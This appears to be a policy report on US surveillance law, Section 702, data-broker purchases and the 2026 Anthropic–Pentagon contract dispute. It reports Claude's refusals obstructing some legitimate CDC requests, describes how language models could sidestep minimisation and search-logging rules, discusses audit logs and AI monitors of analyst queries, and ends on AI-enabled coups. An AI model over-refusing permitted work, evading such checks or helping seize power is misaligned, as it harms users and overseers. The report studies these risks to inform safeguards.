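The clearest evidence of abuse is a FISA court opinion from April 2022, published a year later, which described more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, most of them in 2020 and early 2021. FBI staff had searched for people suspected of joining the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021, and for 133 people arrested during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. One analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign because he thought foreigners were trying to influence it. Justice Department reviewers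 found that only eight of the search terms had a sufficient link to foreign activity. In 1967, General Yarborough had asked a similar question about whether foreigners were influencing the peace movement.

The FBI then changed its software so that a routine search no longer included Section 702 data by default, and required more approvals. The number of searches for Americans, proper and improper, fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, according to the government's fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. In 2025 it rose 34 per cent to 7,413, which an intelligence report called a slight increase. The FBI did not explain the rise in its letter to Congress, and a spokesperson declined to comment to The Record. In 2023 the court reported that about 98 per cent of the searches reviewed had followed the rules. If the same rate had applied to every search in 2022, roughly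 2,400 would have broken them.

Internal rules seem to have cut the searches by more than nine-tenths. Most of the fall came from changes the FBI made itself, so much depends on the people who run it. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it wrote some of those changes into law. A proposal to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House on a tied vote, 212 to 212.

Opponents of a warrant requirement have a serious legal argument that the Fourth Amendment does not always require a warrant when the government is looking for foreign intelligence. An analysis published by the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law likens calling Section 702 searches "warrantless" to calling a microwave oven "unlicensed", since the law doesn't require a warrant for the searches or a licence for the oven. Courts have generally accepted the argument for the collection itself, but the law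 on searches is less settled. In a terrorism case, a federal judge in Brooklyn ruled that the FBI had needed a warrant to search for an American resident's messages, in a decision published in January 2025. The microwave comparison also describes only the present law, which Congress could change to require a warrant.

The practical argument is stronger. Michigan Public (2026) reported the government's claim that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. The government's case has also shifted away from terrorism, and its fact sheet now promotes the law's value against Russia, China and Iran. But the 60 per cent figure measures the value of collecting foreigners' messages, which a warrant rule would not affect. It does not show how often the FBI needs to search for an American quickly and without enough evidence to convince a judge.

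Section 702 expired, at least on paper, on 12 June 2026, for the first time since 2008, after the House failed to extend it. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Democratic support had collapsed that spring after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to lead the intelligence director's office temporarily. Legislators who had trusted the safeguards apparently stopped trusting them when the officials in charge changed.

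Collection continues anyway, because the FISA court had approved the programme for a year in March and the 2008 law keeps such approvals in force until they expire, in this case on 17 March 2027. Companies must still comply, and are still immune from lawsuits when they do.

In November the heads of the intelligence agencies asked Congress to restore the law before the newly elected Congress, with its Democratic majorities, takes office in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wants it restored by then because he expects "a very different 702" from the next Congress. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that a Republican senator plans to attach the law to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The campaign group Demand Progress and 26 other organisations wrote to Congress on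 12 November to oppose this (Demand Progress, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). Negotiators had not settled the question by 18 November. Senator Ron Wyden, who has sought a warrant rule for years, said that week that he had never felt so close to real reform.

If Congress does nothing, from March the government will need a separate court order for each target, as it did under the 1978 Act. On 6 June two Republican Senate committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies find other ways of collecting the same information and, if necessary, to draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap.

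## AI bought for strategic competition and its use at home

Whatever Congress decides about Section 702, American intelligence agencies already hold far more messages and records than their staff can read. They are now buying large language models, AI systems that read and write text, so they will no longer be limited by how much their staff can read. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, links the latest purchases to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which made an American lead in national security AI a main goal. As part of that effort, the Defense Department awarded contracts to leading American AI companies.

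### The price of reading

A shortage of people to read messages limited every secret American interception programme on record. The NSA's computers could pick out telegrams containing a listed name, but a person still had to read each one.

In SHAMROCK's last years, NSA analysts read about 150,000 telegrams a month. If each took one minute, and an analyst worked 160 hours a month, the reading alone needed about 16 people:

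150,000 minutes = 2,500 hours, and 2,500 ÷ 160 ≈ 16 analysts

A language model reads text in units called tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. A telegram of 100 words is roughly 133 tokens, so the month's telegrams come to about 20 million. Suppose the model costs 5 dollars for every million tokens it reads and 25 dollars for every million it writes, which is what Anthropic charged for one of its strongest models in late 2025. If it writes a 20-token note on each telegram, the bill is:

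(20 × 5 dollars) + (3 × 25 dollars) = 175 dollars a month

Sixteen analysts at 100,000 dollars a year each would cost about 133,000 dollars a month, more than 700 times as much. The comparison leaves out the cost of collecting the messages, running a model on secret networks, and paying people to check the results, though there need not be many of them. If the model marked one telegram in 100 as interesting, one analyst could read the 1,500 marked telegrams in 25 hours.

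The 150,000 telegrams were the ones left after computers had searched for listed words. A model is cheap enough to read every message without a list, and this matters more than the saving.

An official who can query a model directly doesn't need the cooperation of a division, which also means fewer people who might object. Such people have resisted domestic surveillance before. Christopher Pyle exposed the Army's files because he happened to see a stack of punch cards during a tour. NSA staff rejected some of the names the Justice Department sent them, and one CIA division refused any involvement in Operation CHAOS.

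AI's ability to read large amounts of text could also protect people. CHAOS analysts indexed every name they came across, partly because they had no time to judge which ones mattered. A model could assess each one, and might have recognised that a request to sing at a peace concert was harmless. Whether it still reported the singer would depend on what officials had asked it to find.

### Data that agencies can buy

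The government can learn a great deal about Americans by buying data instead of intercepting it. Phone apps, websites and advertisers collect people's locations, browsing and purchases, and data brokers sell the records. In Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (July 2026), Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, describes the legal gap that agencies rely on to buy such records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant before the government could make a phone company hand over a week of a customer's location history. In June 2026 it extended the rule to much shorter periods, because even one trip can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. Agencies maintain that these rulings apply only when they compel a company to produce records, and that they can therefore buy similar records from a broker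 without a warrant.

The Defense Department admits that it buys such data but has not disclosed how much. In 2020 Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, which the command said it used for missions overseas. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that gains more than 100 billion records a day. The Defense Intelligence Agency received location data that included phones in the United States, but told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it kept the US data separate and had let staff search it only five times in two and a half years. If that was accurate, the agency's rules were fairly strict, but it had set them itself.

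The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group that also favours reform of Section 702, distinguishes that foreign intelligence power, which has limits written by Congress, from buying data, which takes only a procurement contract. In 2024 the intelligence agencies adopted a framework that promises extra care with "sensitive" purchases. Patel points out that it lets each agency decide what is sensitive, including whether a dataset holds a "substantial" volume of Americans' personal information.

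Before language models, agencies could already combine purchased records, mostly with software that found the same phone number or name in two databases. Language models can also work from what people write and how they write it. In studies that Patel cites, models matched anonymous accounts to public LinkedIn profiles and identified some interview participants whose identifying details researchers had removed. Other studies found that models could infer people's political views from text that never stated them. An analyst could therefore ask a model who in a dataset holds "unAmerican" views, or who is likely to join a protest against immigration raids.

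HUAC spent years holding hearings to collect 324 names from Hollywood. A model could produce a much longer list in an afternoon, though many of the names would probably be wrong. Patel cites a study in which five models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20 to 60 per cent. Newer models may be better calibrated, but even an accurate list would be a problem. Jahoda and Cook's interviewees stopped subscribing to magazines because they feared that a list would identify them correctly.

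### Rules written for human analysts

The second opening is incidental collection. Section 702 is the better-known source, but Executive Order 12333, which governs most interception abroad, allows agencies to collect in bulk without naming a target or being supervised by a court. Under one programme, the NSA recorded almost every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. An American tourist who made a mobile call there would almost certainly have been recorded.

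Agencies use minimisation rules to protect Americans whose data is in these collections. Patel's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, published by Just Security, explains how a language model could defeat each of the main rules without technically breaking it.

Agencies must generally delete unreviewed information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official certifies in writing that it has foreign intelligence value. Writing a justification for each message used to take an analyst's time. An AI model can draft thousands, and an official asked to sign that many will probably do so without much thought.

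Intelligence reports mask an American's name by replacing it with a label such as "USP1". A reader who wants the name has to ask the agency that wrote the report, which records the request. An AI model given enough other material may be able to identify USP1 without anyone making that request.

The rules on searching Section 702 data for Americans apply when someone enters an American's name, email address or other identifier, which leaves a record. But an analyst can ask an AI model who is organising a protest, and the model can find people whose messages never contain the word "protest" without anyone entering an identifier. A warrant requirement for each name would have the same weakness if it applied only to names that analysts typed.

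In Philip Heymann's view, a search begins when a person reads a message. That worked while machines could only sort messages. But if an analyst uses a model to process a million messages and learns from it that one sender is planning a march, the government knows her plans even though no person has read her messages. It now makes more sense to say that a search begins when a system produces a conclusion about someone.

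Patel describes what could happen, but she cites no case in which the NSA has used a language model to get round these rules. She says that any FISA court decisions about AI remain classified. The *Texas Law Review* article says that agencies have probably used AI tools in Section 702 surveillance for at least the last few years, but this isn't evidence of misuse. Agencies could also choose to use software to make the rules stricter, by recording every question and every message that contributed to an answer.

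The label "foreign intelligence" is no narrower than it was in the 1960s. NSPM-7, a 2025 presidential memorandum, directs agencies to counter domestic terrorism and calls for investigating organisations and funders under the law on foreign agents. The government has also designated alleged European affiliates of the antifascist movement as terrorists. Patel argues that such designations could let agencies use foreign intelligence powers on American groups with even a remote connection to them. The administration presents these measures as a response to political violence, and foreign funding of violence would be a proper subject for intelligence. General Yarborough's question in 1967 was also proper, but the agencies went wrong in how they tried to answer it.

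### The Pentagon's "any lawful use" term

Anthropic, an AI company, tried to close some of these openings by contract. It had supplied American defence and intelligence agencies with its model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to 200 million dollars. The terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and attacks targets without a human decision. These were purpose limits, rules that confine a tool to the purposes for which an agency obtained it. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the military was doing with the model.

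In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and accept "all lawful uses", which would let the government use the model for anything the law does not forbid. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy that ordered an "any lawful use" provision in every departmental contract for AI services. The order came in a section headed as a move from "Utopian Idealism" to "Hard-Nosed Realism".

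Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to the Pentagon that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose targets, where a mistake could kill people. Better models might remove the objection about reliability, but they would strengthen the one about surveillance law.

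The Pentagon's chief technology officer replied that no further restriction was necessary because law and Pentagon policy already barred mass surveillance of Americans. Whether that was enough depended largely on what "mass surveillance" covered. The privacy group EPIC, citing *The New York Times*, says the government wanted Anthropic to allow the analysis of bulk commercial data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. If so, the dispute was about the data-broker gap, and the Pentagon considered that kind of analysis lawful.

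A second quarrel concerned the use of Claude in an overseas military operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about this use. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the department that he did not object to the use.

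On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If he refused, the department would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or use a defence production law to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience".

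President Trump answered the next afternoon by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The department later defended a much narrower restriction in court, where government lawyers said contractors could still use Claude for work unconnected with the department, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

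OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that same day. It says the agreement bans mass domestic surveillance. Amodei dismissed its safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. His judgement should be discounted somewhat, because he was criticising a rival that had just taken his customer, but the term "mass domestic surveillance" was ambiguous. If the Pentagon does not regard buying Americans' data as surveillance, it can promise not to conduct mass domestic surveillance and still analyse the data it buys.

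In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". On 5 June Trump replaced President Biden's rules for AI in national security with a new memorandum. It requires that AI always be used consistently with civil liberties, but leaves the details to a framework due in September.

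### Two designations and two rulings

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, which sent the dispute to two courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The federal appeals court in Washington, the only court that reviews designations under the second law, upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September.

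| | Judge Lin | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on national security systems | The supply chain security act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
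| Anthropic's right to be heard | Before the measures took effect | Afterwards was soon enough |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on most claims | The Pentagon may keep excluding Claude |

The courts split largely because the two laws use different definitions. The appeals court said it did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the court also held that the law did not require bad intentions, because it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why".

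The judges also differed about the technology. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Lin found that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version before using it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The appeals court replied that Anthropic still shaped each new version by training it, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old ones forever. Both points are correct, but every AI developer shapes its models by training, so the appeals court's argument would justify excluding any supplier whose judgement the Pentagon disliked.

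The courts interpreted the same events in opposite ways on free speech. Lin noted that nobody in the government had recorded any concern about Anthropic as a supply risk until the dispute became public, and that Michael complained in his memorandum of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The majority in Washington, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without reprisal. The Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January, and acted only when the company refused the term.

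The timing can't settle this, because Anthropic made its final refusal and its public criticism in the same statement. Michael's email is better evidence. An official who believed that a supplier might sabotage American forces would hardly be close to signing a contract with it. In April, news outlets reported that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using a newer Anthropic model called Mythos. That is also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. These facts weaken the claim of a security risk, but they don't prove that criticism was the motive, because Hegseth may instead have wanted to force other companies to accept the term.

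Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought this would be the effect whatever the motive, because the company that replaced Anthropic would know it had to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words described a different kind of threat. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

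The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was also likely to appeal against Lin's ruling. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and the work contractors do for it, but Lin's ruling stops the other agencies she named from enforcing Trump's ban.

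### Who should set the limits

Many people who worry about surveillance would still be uneasy about letting a company decide what a military may do. Voters can't remove Dario Amodei the way they can remove a president. A company that refuses to help with surveillance could later refuse to help with something most voters support, or give up its principles when it needs the revenue.

There is also a practical objection to Anthropic's limits. Michael testified that the company's leaders had told him the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. No commander would want to make that call during an attack. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that national security should not end judicial review and that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a supplier of essential technology taking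 the business while keeping control over lawful military uses. The appeals court had similar concerns in April, when it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* quotes the court's reluctance to manage how the department "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict".

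This is a good argument for the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier, but a weaker one for punishing a supplier that refuses. Nobody disputed the right to switch. Anthropic had offered to help with the change, and Lin's ruling left the department free to make it.

The argument also depends on the law already reflecting what elected representatives want, and the history of interception gives reason to doubt that. An "any lawful use" clause would not have stopped MINARET, because no statute forbade it, or the bulk collection of telephone records, because the FISA court had secretly approved it. In a secret programme, whether a use counts as lawful depends on what the government's lawyers, and perhaps one closed court, believe at the time.

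But a supplier's refusal is also a weak safeguard. In 1945 ITT gave in after the Army suggested it would be the only company to refuse. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. Anthropic still refused, and within three months the Pentagon had eight other suppliers. Even if Anthropic had kept its contract, it could not have seen whether the military was following the terms.

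Anthropic's refusal did make the dispute public. The telegraph companies' bargain stayed secret for 30 years, whereas the 2026 dispute put the government's position on surveillance, its internal memoranda and its emails into court records within months.

A model's training may matter more than the contract. Anthropic trains Claude to weigh values that include privacy and political freedom, and the appeals court treated the resulting refusals as part of the security risk. In the recorded example, the commercial version of Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic fixed the problem. Refusals can obstruct legitimate work, but they can also block improper requests. A government that wants no refusals can ask for a version without the restrictions.

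### What security agencies already do at home

The clearest domestic uses of these technologies are in immigration enforcement and policing. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used FALCON-SA, made by the software company Palantir, to link government and commercial records and find unnoticed connections between people. Intelligence agencies combine data similarly with another Palantir product, Gotham. In April 2025 ICE agreed to pay Palantir about $30 million for a new system, ImmigrationOS, to help choose people for deportation and follow their cases.

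Since 2025, immigration officers have also had a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that compares a person's face with government photographs, and they have used it on American citizens as well as foreigners. An article in Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, argues that the government tends to develop such systems on noncitizens, who have the weakest legal protection, and later extends them to everyone. Watch-listing systems and biometric databases began in immigration enforcement and were later extended in the same way.

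Facial recognition errors have already led to wrongful arrests. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home, in front of his daughters, after software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to security video of a shoplifter. They held him for about 30 hours. In 2024 the city paid him $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based only on a software match.

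The Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, has rules for buying such tools. POGO, an organisation that monitors government conduct, cites an inspector general's report that found systemic failures to follow the department's procurement policies.

The closest recent parallel to the old political files is a 2025 campaign against foreign students and academics who had supported the Palestinians. Officials reportedly planned to use AI to search the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. But at a trial that July, an ICE official testified that many of the names his analysts investigated had come from a private website that lists critics of Israel, which played much the same part as *Red Channels* had in 1950. As far as the testimony showed, people rather than AI did most of the work. A federal judge ruled in September that the campaign violated the First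 Amendment.

In these cases, agencies link records about residents, identify them by their faces and sometimes pursue them for their opinions. Most of the cases are not examples of a security power turning inward, in this report's sense, because the agencies bought the tools for use inside the country. Palantir's software is a partial exception, since intelligence agencies and ICE both rely on it.

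The pattern would be complete if a model that the Pentagon bought for competition with China were used to find the government's critics in Americans' messages or purchased records. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the Pentagon has the models on its classified networks, the agencies hold the data, and the FBI improperly searched Section 702 data for protesters and political donors as recently as 2021. Guariglia (2026), of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that the public might never learn of illegal actions or mistakes by AI in secret programmes. This secrecy is a reason to treat the lack of evidence cautiously, but it is not evidence of abuse. The same reasoning about what might be hidden kept the CIA looking for foreign control of the peace movement.

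## Safeguards the record supports

Congress passed most of its reforms in the 1970s, after the damage was done. AI language models reached American classified networks only in the past few years, so this time lawmakers could set limits before a scandal.

In January 2026, a month before he refused the Pentagon's contract terms, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that democracies should use AI for national defence in all ways "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He treated mass surveillance and mass propaganda against a country's own people as always wrong.

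The rule turns George Kennan's 1946 warning into a test, and it distinguishes reading a foreign ministry's messages from reading a protester's. But it restrains officials only if they notice that they are acting like the rival, and they seldom have. The NSA staff who listened to calls between New York and South America thought they were fighting the drug trade, and the statisticians who made the Army's census tables thought they were helping to win a war. A more specific rule would let people outside the agency see when officials had broken it.

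### Purpose limits that only a vote can change

The 1929 census law set a purpose limit that forbade officials to use people's answers against them. The limit held for more than two years against officials who wanted the answers for security work, because changing it required a vote in Congress. Congress overrode it with Section 1402 only after Pearl Harbor.

A rule made by a president can disappear much faster. In June 2026, Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden's rules on AI in national security by signing a single memorandum. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), the new memorandum directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster.

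A statutory purpose limit for AI could bar agencies from using a model or dataset obtained for foreign intelligence to draw conclusions about people inside the country without a judge's order. Software could enforce part of this limit by labeling each dataset with the reason the agency acquired it and rejecting any query whose stated purpose does not match.

The weak point is that officials write the stated purpose, and they have broadened the meaning of "foreign intelligence" before. A limit can also fail if it protects only individuals' identities. The Army's tables named nobody, but they showed which city blocks to clear. A model could likewise map the neighbourhoods most likely to protest without identifying anyone, so the limit should cover conclusions about groups as well as individuals.

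### The bills of 2026

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic prompted several senators, mostly Democrats, to propose limits of this kind. They still supported military use of AI. The *AI Guardrails Act* (Office of Sen. Elissa Slotkin, 2026) calls for the Defense Department to adopt it "at speed and at scale", and the *RAIDA One Pager* (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, 2026) says a bill Coons wrote with Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, calls for the same. Republicans on that committee accepted much of the Coons–Reed text into the annual defence bill.

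| Measure | What it would do about surveillance at home | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Act (Slotkin) | Ban the Defense Department from using AI for domestic mass surveillance | Introduced in March |
| Secure and Accountable Military AI Act (Gillibrand) | Ban mass surveillance, and require senior approval and notice to Congress for other domestic surveillance with AI | Introduced on 2 June |
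| Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act (Coons and Reed) | Ban military AI for mass surveillance of people inside the country | Introduced on 8 June, then the basis of the Senate text |
| Senate defence bill | Restrict military AI used on individuals in the country | Approved by committee in June |
| House defence bill | Tell the Pentagon to revise its own AI directive | Passed by the House in July |
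| Government Surveillance Reform Act | Limit purchases of Americans' data and tighten foreign intelligence law | Pending |

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the Senate defence bill would ban the military from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, considers the bill less specific on domestic surveillance than its rivals. Both can be right, since a ban can list many activities without specifying which data it covers. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

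The House passed its defense bill by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October the Senate version had not advanced beyond committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong limits into the final text (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

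Even the strictest of the military AI bills would bind only the Defense Department. That includes the NSA but leaves out the FBI, which made the improper Section 702 searches, and ICE, which runs the most visible AI surveillance at home. The bills' limits also depend on what counts as surveillance, and the Pentagon doesn't count buying data.

A House amendment proposed in June shows how easily a ban can leave that gap open. The text, posted by the House Rules Committee (2026), would deny the Pentagon money for AI used in domestic surveillance that would require a warrant if a police officer did it, or that would breach the Privacy Act, a 1974 law on government records. Agencies maintain that they need no warrant to buy location data, so by their reading the first part would not cover such purchases.

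A ban on the purchases themselves would be clearer. The House passed one, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. The idea has unusually broad support. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) argued in April that AI makes closing the gap more urgent, and privacy groups and Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, make the same recommendation. The defence bill could also make matters worse if supporters of Section 702 add its renewal to the bill. The same law could then forbid the military to use AI for surveillance at home while renewing the military's largest known source of Americans' messages.

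### Searches on another agency's behalf

The Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs had the NSA listen to calls that the bureau could not lawfully tap, and the FBI sent the NSA the names of hundreds of Americans without having to justify any of them to a judge. Congress could prevent this by forbidding an agency to run a search for another agency that could not lawfully run the search itself.

AI systems could make such a rule easier to apply. Every question reaches the software with the user's identity attached, so the system can check which agency is asking and which rules bind it before answering. But the rules have gaps. The FISA court approves rules for FBI searches of Section 702 data, but Just Security points out that no comparable rules govern the bureau's searches for Americans in data collected under Executive Order 12333. Those searches require only a "valid purpose".

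Barriers between agencies can also do harm. In August 2001 an FBI analyst told a criminal investigator that he could not join the search for a future September 11 hijacker because of rules separating intelligence from police work. The 9/11 Commission concluded that she had misunderstood the rules. A workable ban would need to let agencies pass on specific warnings quickly.

The barrier also matters less than it did. In 1970 only the NSA had the equipment to listen to those calls. Today the FBI or a police department can buy its own language model and location database, so it doesn't have to ask another agency for help.

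### Records of every question

MINARET's reports had no serial numbers, and the NSA destroyed its drug reports, so later officials could find little. The FBI's recent abuses came to light partly because its systems logged each search, and Justice Department reviewers could check the logs.

A log of the names typed into a search is no longer enough, because a language model can find people by what they wrote. The log would have to keep the whole question, the messages the model used and the people named in its answer. A model can also write its own search terms or pass the work to another program, so the log should include those steps.

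An outside body would then have to read it, and sampling may not catch rare abuses. Suppose that analysts ask a system a million questions a year and 100 of them are improper. The chance that an inspector who reads 1,000 at random finds at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10 per cent

She would need to read about 30,000 entries to have a 95 per cent chance. A second AI model could read every entry, provided that the agency under inspection had not chosen or instructed it. But the log may not explain why the first model reached its answer. Just Security notes that a model may answer the same question differently the second time, and that its statements can be impossible to trace to a source. Requiring a model to cite documents helps with tracing, but a cited document isn't always the reason for the answer.

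The outside reader also needs protection from the people it inspects. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which found little value in the NSA's phone records programme, would be an obvious choice for the role, but President Trump dismissed its Democratic members in January 2025, leaving it without enough members to act.

### Expiry dates

Section 1402 lapsed in 1947 without a campaign to repeal it. SHAMROCK had no authorising law that could expire, and it ran for 30 years. An expiry date makes supporters of a power defend it again in public and gives opponents something to bargain with. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, when the section of the Patriot Act used to justify it was due to expire.

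Congress could make approval for each domestic use of AI expire after a few years, and require new approval when a supplier replaces the model with a much more capable one. Without the second requirement, an official's approval of a model that sorts messages by keyword would also cover an upgraded model that infers political views.

Surveillance can continue after the law authorizing it expires. Section 702 lapsed in June, but existing court approvals have kept its collection going. Congress could write the next version so that the approvals end with the law. It would also have to decide what happens to the messages agencies have already collected. If an agency has trained a model on those messages, deleting them doesn't remove what the model learned.

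### Telling the people affected

People did not know the CIA was opening their letters, so they did not sue. The Keith case, by contrast, began when defendants asked whether the government had listened in on them. The Supreme Court's ruling led the NSA to drop its watch lists the following year.

A notice rule for AI could require an agency to tell a person when a system's conclusion contributed to a decision against them, such as a refused visa, a lost clearance or an arrest. A judge could delay the notice during a continuing investigation. Amodei proposes that anyone facing adverse government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government used against them. Such access would have been useful to Xiaoxing Xi, who needed other physicists to explain that his emails did not describe a secret device.

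Governments can make notice useless. Truman's loyalty programme gave employees written charges, but one of them, Dorothy Bailey, never learned who had accused her. In 2012 the government's lawyer told the Supreme Court that defendants would learn if the evidence against them came from Section 702, but prosecutors gave no such notice until October 2013, five years after the law passed. Police can also use a tip to begin an investigation, collect the evidence again by ordinary means and never mention the tip.

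Notice doesn't help people who are watched but never charged or refused anything. For them, the nearest substitute would be a published count of the people watched, though the NSA has refused to say how many Americans' communications it collects under Section 702.

### Contract terms

The telegraph companies asked for a written assurance in 1945, settled for spoken ones, and never checked what the government did with their customers' telegrams. Today's AI contracts are an improvement because they are in writing, but checking what the government does is still the weak point.

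In *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, Duffy points to OpenAI's published Q&A about its Pentagon agreement, in which the company said it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but did not expect to have to. OpenAI had also negotiated some technical restrictions, but Duffy argues that its only means of enforcing the contract is to leave. To do that, the company would have to know about the breach, give up the revenue and risk the treatment that Anthropic received.

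Contract terms also depend on what the supplier objects to. According to The Spokesman-Review, which cites *The New York Times*, Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under FISA, and refused only its use on bulk commercial data about Americans. FISA material includes Americans' messages to and from foreign targets. So the strictest supplier's terms would still have let the NSA use Claude to read the messages at the centre of the Section 702 dispute.

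A stronger contract would define surveillance to include purchased and incidentally collected data, and let an outside auditor with security clearance report breaches to the company and Congress. The government would have to agree to this, and it now has eight suppliers that accepted "lawful operational use". Duffy concludes that setting the limits is Congress's job. Amodei apparently agrees at least in part, since he writes that neither governments nor companies can safely be trusted with AI on their own.

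### People who refuse or report

Secret programmes need staff, and any of them may reveal what they know. In 1945, telegraph executives feared that the communications workers' union would expose them, and in 1970 Christopher Pyle exposed the Army's files.

Even dictators rely on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the government, and these people can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that AI could remove this check. AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, weapons development and hacking could replace soldiers and civil servants and be loyal to a single leader. A head of state, a military official or the head of an AI company could then seize power with very little help from other people, even in an established democracy.

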